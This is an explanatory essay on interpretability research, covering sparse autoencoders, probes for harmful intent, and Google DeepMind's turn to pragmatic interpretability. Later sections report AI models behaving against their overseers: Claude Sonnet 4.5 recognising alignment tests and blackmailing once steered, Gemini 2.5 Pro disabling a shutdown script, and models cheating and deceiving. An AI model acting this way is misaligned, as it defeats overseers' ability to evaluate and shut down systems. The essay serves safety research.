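Most published circuits at the time came from small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because only the large model could do them. To answer one, a model has to identify the right answer and give its letter. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters gave the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. It reached 32 per cent when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, so it seemed able to identify some answers that it could not match to a letter. The full model gave the right letter 68 per cent of the time. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla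 matches an answer to its letter, not how it identifies the right answer.

The researchers measured how much each of Chinchilla's roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLPs directly raised the correct letter's logit. Forty-five of them accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of those components with their outputs on another question. The model mostly gave the correct letter for the other question, so those components carried the answer.

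The most interesting components were heads that attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. The researchers wanted to know what information these heads use to find that letter. They showed that they could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list. If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

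Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' behaviour as a short computer program, but admitted that the names they gave its variables were only roughly right. They thought a more detailed account would probably have to use the network's own arithmetic. Shlegeris and Greenblatt came to suspect something similar at Redwood. Lieberum and colleagues called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory", and most of the circuit remained undiscovered. Their methods found the important components of a large model, but did not make it much clearer what those components compute.

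The team's next study, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), focused on MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left unexplained in GPT-2 small. It examined how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

The researchers could trace most of the steps from a name to a sport. Early attention heads move the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then process the combined name, after which a linear probe can read the sport from the activations, and later heads move it to the output. But the researchers could not explain how the five MLP layers turn the name into the sport. Each layer has about 10,000 neurons, and the computation was spread across many of them.

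The researchers tested whether the first of these layers give each name a distinctive code, unrelated to the sport, and the later ones use that code to look up the sport. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance on new athletes until the lookup begins. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose steadily through the layers that were supposed to be producing codes, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The researchers suspected that a looser version was partly true, but found it very hard to prove or refute.

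The researchers essentially gave up after six or seven person-months. In hindsight they were not surprised, because memorised facts may have no structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help a model work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to store the two facts separately, and nothing in training pushes it to store them in a way people can read. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and found these no easier to interpret.

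Nanda and colleagues counted this as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model. They suggested treating the layers that look up facts as a black box, and using probes and SAEs to study what the activations represent after the lookup. This narrower goal was sensible, since most of what people fear from AI systems would presumably involve more than recalling a fact. But they acknowledged that without understanding the layers, it might be hard to check that one has found every fact they supply.

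### The bet on SAEs

SAEs suited the new approach because they describe what activations represent without requiring anyone to explain how the model computed them. In 2024 the team published two new designs and Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. One design, the JumpReLU SAE, sets an item's strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The original SAE penalty adds up the items' strengths, which pushes the SAE to underestimate them. The JumpReLU penalty avoids this by counting the active items instead.

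Researchers usually judged a new SAE design by its reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of dictionary items active on each token. If two SAEs both used 50 items per token, the one with the smaller error was considered better. This comparison is convenient because it doesn't require knowing a model's true features.

However, a better score does not necessarily mean a more useful dictionary. Suppose a model represents "dog" by the activations (2, 0) and "brown" by (0, 1), so that a brown dog gives (2, 1). An SAE has one item for each property and may use only one item per input. It reconstructs a black dog and a brown chair perfectly. For a brown dog, it does best by using the dog item and returning (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the three inputs are equally common, the average error is 0.33.

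If a third item is added in the direction of (2, 1), the SAE uses it for brown dogs, and the error falls to zero with still only one item per input. By the usual measure, the dictionary has improved. But the dog item, which used to respond to every dog, no longer responds to brown ones, so anyone using it to detect dogs would miss half of them. Researchers call this feature absorption, because a specific item has absorbed part of a more general item's role. It is one of several known faults that made the DeepMind team doubt whether SAEs were finding a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist.

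### Detecting harmful intent

The team decided to test SAEs on a task that might be useful for reasons unrelated to interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025, in informal notes that they did not think would make a good paper.

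The task was to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The answer should be the same whether or not the prompt includes a jailbreak, meaning text designed to get around a model's refusals, and whether or not the jailbreak works. The researchers also included prompts that contain harmful text but ask for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. They trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another, which included jailbreaks and rewordings absent from the training set.

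| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Prompts that only look toxic, and an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Innocent uses of harmful text | Count the words, or ignore that instruction | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

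The results on unfamiliar data mattered most, because the team thought SAE probes might do better there than linear probes. On familiar data, it expected linear probes to do at least as well. A linear probe can use any combination of activations, so it might pick up accidental differences between the two training sets and then fail on other data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features has less freedom to do this. If those features corresponded to real concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should have to rely on those concepts.

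All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers evaluated them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

No single SAE item could match the linear probe, even on the training data. Probes that combined several items did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data, though Smith and colleagues say in one place that this took about 20 items and in another that it took 5. On unfamiliar data, these probes did noticeably worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

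The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the information that a probe needs to recognise harmful intent in a new setting, and no choice of items could have recovered it.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so no SAE could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. That makes the task a poor way to look for an advantage. But the team had said that coming close to the probe would also count in SAEs' favour, provided they did the task in a different way, and the SAEs didn't come close enough.

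### Attempts to repair the SAEs

The comparison may have been unfair to the Gemma Scope SAEs. The team had trained the SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted to look like users' prompts, not on real conversations. If harmful intent shows up mostly in chat, the training data may have contained too few examples for the SAEs to learn it.

The researchers therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data, and separately trained the existing ones further on it. Both methods helped about equally, and the second took less work. It closed about half the gap to the linear probes, and the best single dictionary item came close to the linear probe in some cases. The researchers then tried several variations. They reset some dictionary items at random, in case all of them were already in use and could not adapt to chat, and they added the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data. None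 of the variations made a clear difference to the probes.

Smith and colleagues worked on another fault as well. Some dictionary items were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often had no obvious meaning. The penalty in JumpReLU SAEs does nothing to prevent this, because it depends only on the average number of active items. If item $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the $p_i$, so one item active on half of all tokens costs the same as five items that are each active on a tenth. The researchers added a second term, which in outline gives

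$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets how common an item can be before the extra term dominates. With $p_0$ at 0.1, the single common item now costs 3 and the five rarer ones cost 1 in total. This got rid of most of the very common items and raised the reconstruction error only slightly. But the researchers were not sure that they had fixed anything. Training may simply have split each obscure item into several rarer ones that were just as obscure, or the common items may have meant something that nobody had worked out.

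They also criticised the usual readability score for a dictionary, which averages all its items equally. An SAE could score very well by having thousands of items that each recognise one particular pair of words, even if a few unreadable items did nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting each item by how often it is active avoids this, and the team recommended reporting both averages.

The SAEs did help the researchers find faults in the data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while the harmful requests were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

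### Whether SAEs could have won

The team was no longer sure that its original argument was right. It had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own SAE latent. That assumption may be wrong, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Perhaps the concepts are simple, but the SAEs learned them badly or missed some. Or the SAEs may have represented accidental patterns in the training data as well as they represented the real concepts, so a probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

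Better training might fix a badly learned concept, but the problem would be more basic if good SAEs did not isolate the concepts people care about. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once, and the experiment could not separate them.

### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader basis for judging the method than a single task does. It used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both this study and the DeepMind notes, so the two aren't fully independent, though the study's lead researchers were at MIT and used different data.

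The study simulates a practitioner who wants the best probe, regardless of method. The practitioner trains probes with five ordinary methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and measures it on test data. They then repeat the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are worth having, the test results should improve.

With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would get very slightly worse. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they tested the probes with as few as two training examples, and separately with one answer much rarer than the other. SAE probes gave no average improvement in either case. They also deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples. This made validation data unreliable, so they compared an SAE probe directly with an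 ordinary linear one, and again found no average advantage for the SAE probe.

SAE probes also did worse overall when the test data differed from the training data. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". An SAE item labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The item seems to have represented mainly an English phrase rather than the concept described by its label.

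The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 to test whether newer ones made better probes. Researchers had steadily reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity over that period. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, therefore warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

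Several results that first favoured SAEs did not hold up under a better comparison. Anthropic's researchers had found a small advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology, with probes that used the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they let SAE probes use the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent after they built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt. This happened repeatedly during the project, and the researchers found it discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

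SAEs again helped to find errors in data. The output of one SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and inspection showed that the feature was often correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. An ordinary linear probe could find the same kind of error, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, which is one of the few clear wins for SAEs in the study.

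Other groups' results pointed mostly the same way. Smith and colleagues cite disappointing attempts to use SAEs to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge, as well as Apollo's study of deception, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. They also cite one in which SAE probes did better on safety-related data, though only against ordinary probes that used a single token. They did not see their own work as a case against SAEs in general, because probing is only a proxy for usefulness.

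### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They planned to continue interpretability research by studying how training changes a model, models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. They did not rule out using SAEs or returning to work on them. The team changed its goals more broadly in December 2025.

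The harmful-intent result alone did not change the team's direction. Nanda later explained that he had weighed it alongside other failed applications, the known faults of SAEs, and their few successes, which seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He thought that if SAEs were really a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

The decision also depended on how much effort SAEs were taking up. Training them requires a large upfront investment, and much of the field was working on them. Smith and colleagues thought so much effort made most sense if SAEs might transform interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they suspected the field had over-invested, even though SAEs had some value.

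They still valued SAEs for turning up things nobody had thought to look for, such as the question marks. They advised anyone continuing with SAEs to spend less effort on reducing reconstruction error and more on finding and fixing specific faults. They saw a promising sign in Matryoshka SAEs, a recent design that seemed to reduce feature absorption a good deal.

This judgment fits the evidence fairly well. The experiments had tested SAEs on concepts that people could already name, where SAEs are least likely to be needed. The team cut back on trying to perfect SAEs but did not claim that they had failed at discovery. It is harder to tell whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery, because other methods could also have found the problems with the question marks and the mislabelled sentences.

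### Researchers who disagreed

Sam Marks copied an exchange from X into the comments. In it, Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that he cared about learning what is inside a model, not about any particular method. He thought only methods that work without labelled examples could teach researchers something new. Nanda agreed that SAEs were still promising for this kind of discovery. He said the team had tested the more ambitious hopes that SAEs would represent concepts cleanly and break a model down completely.

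Marks did not think the experiments had tested even that. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. He had never seen a strong reason to expect such classifiers to work better.

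This is a good objection to using the result as proof that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts, and the team had come to share some of the doubt behind it. The objection matters less for the decision to put less work into SAEs. Nanda replied that developers need to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

Another commenter thought the task favoured linear probes. The researchers had chosen a human concept and trained a probe to find it, whereas SAEs are meant to find the concepts a model uses, which may be slightly different. The commenter compared this to a general who must understand his foreign troops' idea of honour, rather than his own, to predict what they will do. A fairer test would measure whether SAEs help predict the model's behaviour, for instance whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. None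 of the probing experiments did this, so they don't show whether SAEs are good for studying how a model makes its decisions.

Marks also drew a conclusion that was in one way broader than the team's. He did not count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify and never examine the direction it finds. He argued that when such a probe beats an SAE, the task needed less interpretability than people thought, which should slightly lower expectations of the whole field, not only of SAEs. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and now did little mechanistic work.

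But Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where people cannot collect examples that isolate what they are worried about. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is true or what it expects them to believe, and the two usually produce the same answers. A linear probe needs examples where the answers differ. With an SAE, a researcher might read the features' labels and remove the features that should not matter. Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies, and they removed that reliance without using any examples labelled by gender.

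Deleting the gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, and Marks admitted that this made the demonstration less impressive. Someone also asked him whether the problem would arise in practice, since a developer willing to work on interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing examples. That is probably true for many tasks, but it is less clear for deception by a capable model, because nobody can be sure that examples made on purpose resemble real deception.

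### Hendrycks and Hiscott against the field

Two months after the announcement, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used it to argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Their essay in AI Frontiers opens by claiming that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, and contrasts this with an April essay by Dario Amodei calling for more of it. That claim overstates the decision, which concerned research on SAEs, though they describe it correctly later in the essay.

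Most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument does not depend on DeepMind. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the overall behaviour is hard to derive from them. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, because a model that could be summarised so briefly would hardly need to be so big. Any short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

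The point about unusual cases is a strong argument against calling an explanation complete, and the DeepMind circuit studies support it. Chinchilla's heads followed a simple rule on ordinary questions but only partly followed it when the answer letters changed. Still, a developer who wants to know why a model gave one bad answer may not mind that most of those terabytes remain unexplained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has an interest in its success. The approach also resembles the probes and steering vectors that interpretability researchers already use. The success of DeepMind's linear probe is encouraging for such methods, and it shows that at least one important property is easy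 to read inside a complex network. This result also suggests that people can learn useful things by looking inside a model, provided they already know what they are looking for, although AI Frontiers presents it as a failure of interpretability.

Their recommendations were more moderate than the essay's title. They wanted the field to receive less money and attention, and they wanted safety plans to assume that it would not succeed, but they did not ask researchers to stop altogether. DeepMind's result gives some support to the advice about planning, since safety plans should not rely on a method that has not yet beaten simple alternatives. It gives much less support to cutting all mechanistic research, because the experiments tested only one kind.

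### Potts's reply to sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered this kind of scepticism in August 2025, in a paper for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* addresses the broader conclusions that people drew from results like these, though it does not discuss DeepMind's decision or SAEs. Potts prefers to judge the field claim by claim. He has watched several subjects, including neural networks, go from unfashionable to central, and is wary of dismissing a whole area.

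He disputes the complaint that interpretability has never improved anything. In 2013, researchers built a better image classifier by using a new method for seeing what such classifiers respond to. The discovery of induction heads later helped engineers design alternatives to the transformer. He also counts research on how transformers keep track of word order, which led to methods for handling much longer texts. Some of this is interpretability only in a broad sense, as he acknowledges, and little of it resembles a complete account of a network. Still, the examples are enough to show that studying a model's internals is not always a waste of effort.

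Potts finds safety much harder to defend as a reason for interpretability research. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions, without finding a circuit or set of weights responsible for it. Potts writes that he would have been convinced if interpretability had played a real part, and that he still has no success story to cite.

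If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise. He advises the field to diversify away from AI safety. That advice may suit a university researcher, who can justify the work if it improves models or reveals something about language, but it was less useful to DeepMind's team, which wanted interpretability to help make AI safe and had just found that its main method performed worse than a linear probe on a safety task.

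## Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to hope that researchers could understand everything important that happens inside a neural network. In July 2025, four months after his team cut back its SAE research, he told Wiblin that this hope had not worked out. In December, the team announced that it had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal and would judge its work by results on concrete safety problems.

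### How Nanda's view changed

Nanda entered the field around 2021, when the ambitious goal looked promising. Olah, who later became his boss at Anthropic, had found neurons in image models that detect curves and others that respond to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda then studied a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He examined its weights and found that it used trigonometry, a method nobody had given it. He knew the approach might well fail on large models, but thought the chance of getting very far justified trying.

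80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published the July interview. In it, Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He no longer thought it could guarantee that a model is not deceptive, because researchers would always leave enough of the model unexplained that deception could go undetected. He did not expect any other method to provide that guarantee, which he compared to promising that a particular person will never betray you. He said developers would have to combine several imperfect safeguards.

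This made him more interested in cheap tools. A monitor could double what Google spends on running Gemini, its main language model, whereas a probe costs almost nothing. But he warned that people would be too impressed by his team's nearly perfect probe for harmful requests. Few people had yet had a chance to attack such a probe in a real product, and he considered its performance under attack a crucial question.

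Nanda thought interpretability attracted too many people compared with other safety research, partly because its puzzles are so appealing, but he did not want the field to shrink drastically.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Google DeepMind's December announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, takes its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran alignment tests, which measure how often a model does something its developers would not want, such as blackmailing someone. Sonnet's rate was unexpectedly 0 per cent. It was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

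A small Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to suppress this recognition. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how they made it. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and on another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. In outline,

$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{user}}, \qquad x' = x - \beta v$$

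where $x$ is an activation vector during the alignment test, $x'$ is the vector that replaces it and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

The researchers made this vector from only one pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although people had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda's team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

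The 8 per cent is hard to interpret because a steering vector can change more than researchers intend. In an invented example, the first prompt's activations exceed the second's by 3 for "this is a test" and by 1 for "be careful not to do harm". Subtracting the vector of these differences reduces both. If the model then blackmails someone, it may be doing what it would have done in real use, or the researchers may have caused the blackmail by making the model less careful.

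Nanda's team itself raises the possibility that Sonnet would never have misbehaved otherwise, and that the vector induced the behaviour because it contained concepts related to misalignment. The team doesn't believe this happened but doesn't explain why. One check would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

Lindsey told Nanda's team that several vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail. Those vectors may have suppressed only the mention and left Sonnet's recognition of the test intact, or the vectors that did lead to blackmail may have had some additional effect. To settle this, researchers have to choose the vector by how well it suppresses recognition and look at the misbehaviour rate only at the end. If they chose whichever vector produced the most blackmail, they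 would be selecting for side effects.

The result is good evidence that 0 per cent was too low, but 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly suppressed the recognition, which would make the 8 per cent figure too low, but its side effects could make it too high. Nanda's team also considers current alignment tests highly contrived.

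### The procedure

The team considers everything it could do to help AGI go well, then chooses problems that seem essential, suit interpretability researchers and can be studied on current models. It then works roughly as follows, with Sonnet as the example.

1. State a theory of impact. Developers need to measure how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. Here the goal is to stop models from acting differently when people test them.
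3. Find a proxy task that can be measured today. Take a current model that acts differently when it recognises a test, and try to suppress the difference.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or probing. Develop something more complicated only if these fail.
5. Check whether success on the proxy task still indicates progress towards the goal, and change the task if it doesn't.

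The last step matters because researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model has written something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that lies strategically.

The team's example of the fourth step is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown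 took priority, it always complied.

The researchers stopped there without looking at the model's activations. Testing their explanation by changing the instructions gave them better evidence than the model's written reasoning alone, which can be misleading. But the explanation may not apply to other companies' models. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

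Simple methods do not always work. In a project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. They first tried removing the unwanted concept's direction from the gradients, an approach that McGrath at Goodfire also reports to be ineffective. Because the task was fixed, they could tell when a method had failed. After several failures, they instead removed the concept from the model's activations during training, which worked.

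Researchers can also start a project without a task and explore whatever interests them, provided they start with something likely to matter, such as the reasoning of a recent model. They should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once before moving on.

In one project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared the token-by-token predictions of a model trained to reason at length with those of its base model. The two mostly agreed, but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was reasonably good at reconsidering too. This suggested that reasoning training might mainly have taught the model *when* to reconsider. To test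 this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team wants such checks not to rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, the label "evaluation awareness" on an SAE feature is weaker evidence than a change in how often the model blackmails someone. Redwood's researchers had learned something similar in 2022, when they could calculate a score for an explanation but did not know what the score meant.

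The Sonnet work did not follow the five steps, but began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking an insight at the end, but not very helpful during research. Nanda's team accepts that this approach has worked well for him, and attributes its success to his good judgment and his early access to new models, since almost any exploration of a new model may find something. The Sonnet example is therefore good evidence for using simple methods and working on practical problems, but weak evidence that researchers should choose a task first.

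### The reasons for the change

The team's first reason is that models have become better subjects for interpretability research. Researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently when tested, but had seen only slight signs of this before 2025. Current models also sometimes cheat on tasks or deceive people. Researchers can now train a model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal, so they know what a tool should find when they test it on that model. These changes would justify more practical work even if reverse-engineering were going well.

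However, the team was disappointed with reverse-engineering, including its own attempts. SAE reconstructions still differ from a model's activations, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Part of the error is meaningful, because larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones left in it. Models that act as agents are even harder to explain, because their behaviour depends on long texts, tools and repeated exchanges as well as on a single pass through the network.

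Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, as Redwood's researchers had found in GPT-2 small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attention head adds 2 to the right answer's logit. When researchers remove the head, two later heads add 1.5 more between them. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the head appears to be a quarter as important as it normally is. The researchers cannot correct the figure, because the experiment does not show how much the other heads compensated. Much of circuit research depends on this kind of experiment.

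The team's impression is that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on the structure but very little on the heuristics. Greenblatt had found much the same at Redwood when he studied how small models choose between "is" and "was". Nanda's team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out why a model resisted shutdown. Such a partial explanation would not be enough to rule out deception, which the team no longer expects to do.

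The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values research that would help in that case.

### If a premise is wrong

These reasons support different parts of the new approach, so someone can reject one reason and still accept much of the approach. A researcher who cares mainly about understanding networks, not about AGI, has little need for a theory of impact or a stepping-stone goal. The team would still advise that researcher to test ideas on measurable tasks, because it is easy to believe a false explanation in any science.

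The team says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they can tell whether they are succeeding. Someone who is confident that AGI is decades away can reject the urgency and still accept this argument for feedback.

If AGI is very different from today's language models, practical results on Sonnet or Gemini may not carry over. The team points out that the same is true of most experimental safety research. Much of reverse-engineering would not carry over either. Someone who expects AGI to be very different might prefer basic questions that have stayed relevant across several kinds of network, such as how superposition works.

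The premise about shorter steps is more contentious. The team thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should also be judged by its results on practical tasks, not by how much it reduces reconstruction error. This is fair if a partial explanation is partly useful. But Greenblatt argued in 2023 that an explanation of 90 per cent of a large model might cover only abilities that nobody worries about. If so, a method could do badly on every practical task until its explanation was nearly complete, and following the team's rule would end the research too early. However, researchers who exempt their work from practical tests need another way to tell whether they are on the right track, and reconstruction error has been a poor guide.

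The team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, and does not claim that it is impossible or should stop. But it argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with practical work. The team answers the objection that it is just giving up with "In a strictly technical sense yes", but says it is optimistic about achieving the goals that reverse-engineering was meant to serve.

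### Objections in the comments

The longest discussion under Google DeepMind's announcement began with a commenter who distrusted its style of reasoning. He argued that people who focus on impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, because almost nobody can explain in advance what impact a breakthrough will have. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

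In the announcement, the team had partly conceded that the biggest insights come from undirected research, writing "We think this might be true!" It wanted some researchers to keep doing such work, though its members disagreed about how many. But it thought that curiosity-driven research already attracted too many people, and that many researchers continue unproductive projects for too long. It also thought that recognizing a great idea is harder than persisting with one.

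That answers the point about Newton and Darwin fairly well. They are famous because they succeeded, so their example does not show how often undirected research leads nowhere. Still, a strict demand for a theory of impact would have excluded some of the best work in history. Two weeks also seems very short for a fundamental question, though the team allows more time when experiments are slow and lets researchers return to a problem with a different method. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers worry about.

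The critic's second complaint was that much of AI safety research had become too incremental to solve the problem. "Everyone sure seems to have given up", he wrote, and he feared that new researchers would never learn what a fundamental solution might look like. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, such as forecasts and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled. But he still feared that it would drift, and that a project to stop models from recognising tests might begin as an attempt to fix the models and end up producing evidence for politicians and company leaders.

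Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that many people simply believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk, because it has produced the vast majority of progress elsewhere. He thought several kinds of work could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. His list included AI control, monitoring models' written reasoning, and interpreting reasoning models.

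Shah and the critic never agreed on whether incremental safety work helps. The critic thought it might well do as much harm as good, so he preferred research aimed at a deep understanding of intelligence, and he counted mechanistic interpretability among the few fields that clearly helped. Shah thought incremental work could backfire but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. Their dispute is about AI safety in general, so no result on SAEs or probes would settle it. A third participant suggested that the field had once favored principled approaches too heavily and might now be overcorrecting.

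One reader raised a narrower objection to the team's choice of test cases. The team prefers problems that occur naturally in real models and is wary of toy models and artificial problems, but the reader thought artificial cases would often be better guides to the future. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the first few words of its answer for it, such as "My secret is". This works well on current models, but a smarter model might recognise the trick, and researchers could simulate that today by teaching a model about it. A team member replied that he was happy to use an artificial model to test a specific prediction, but doubted that findings from exploring such a model freely would generalise. The reader largely agreed.

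Another commenter proposed letting researchers continue without a proxy task if they could explain why one was hard to find for their problem and why further work was still worthwhile. The author accepted this exception but called it "a high bar".

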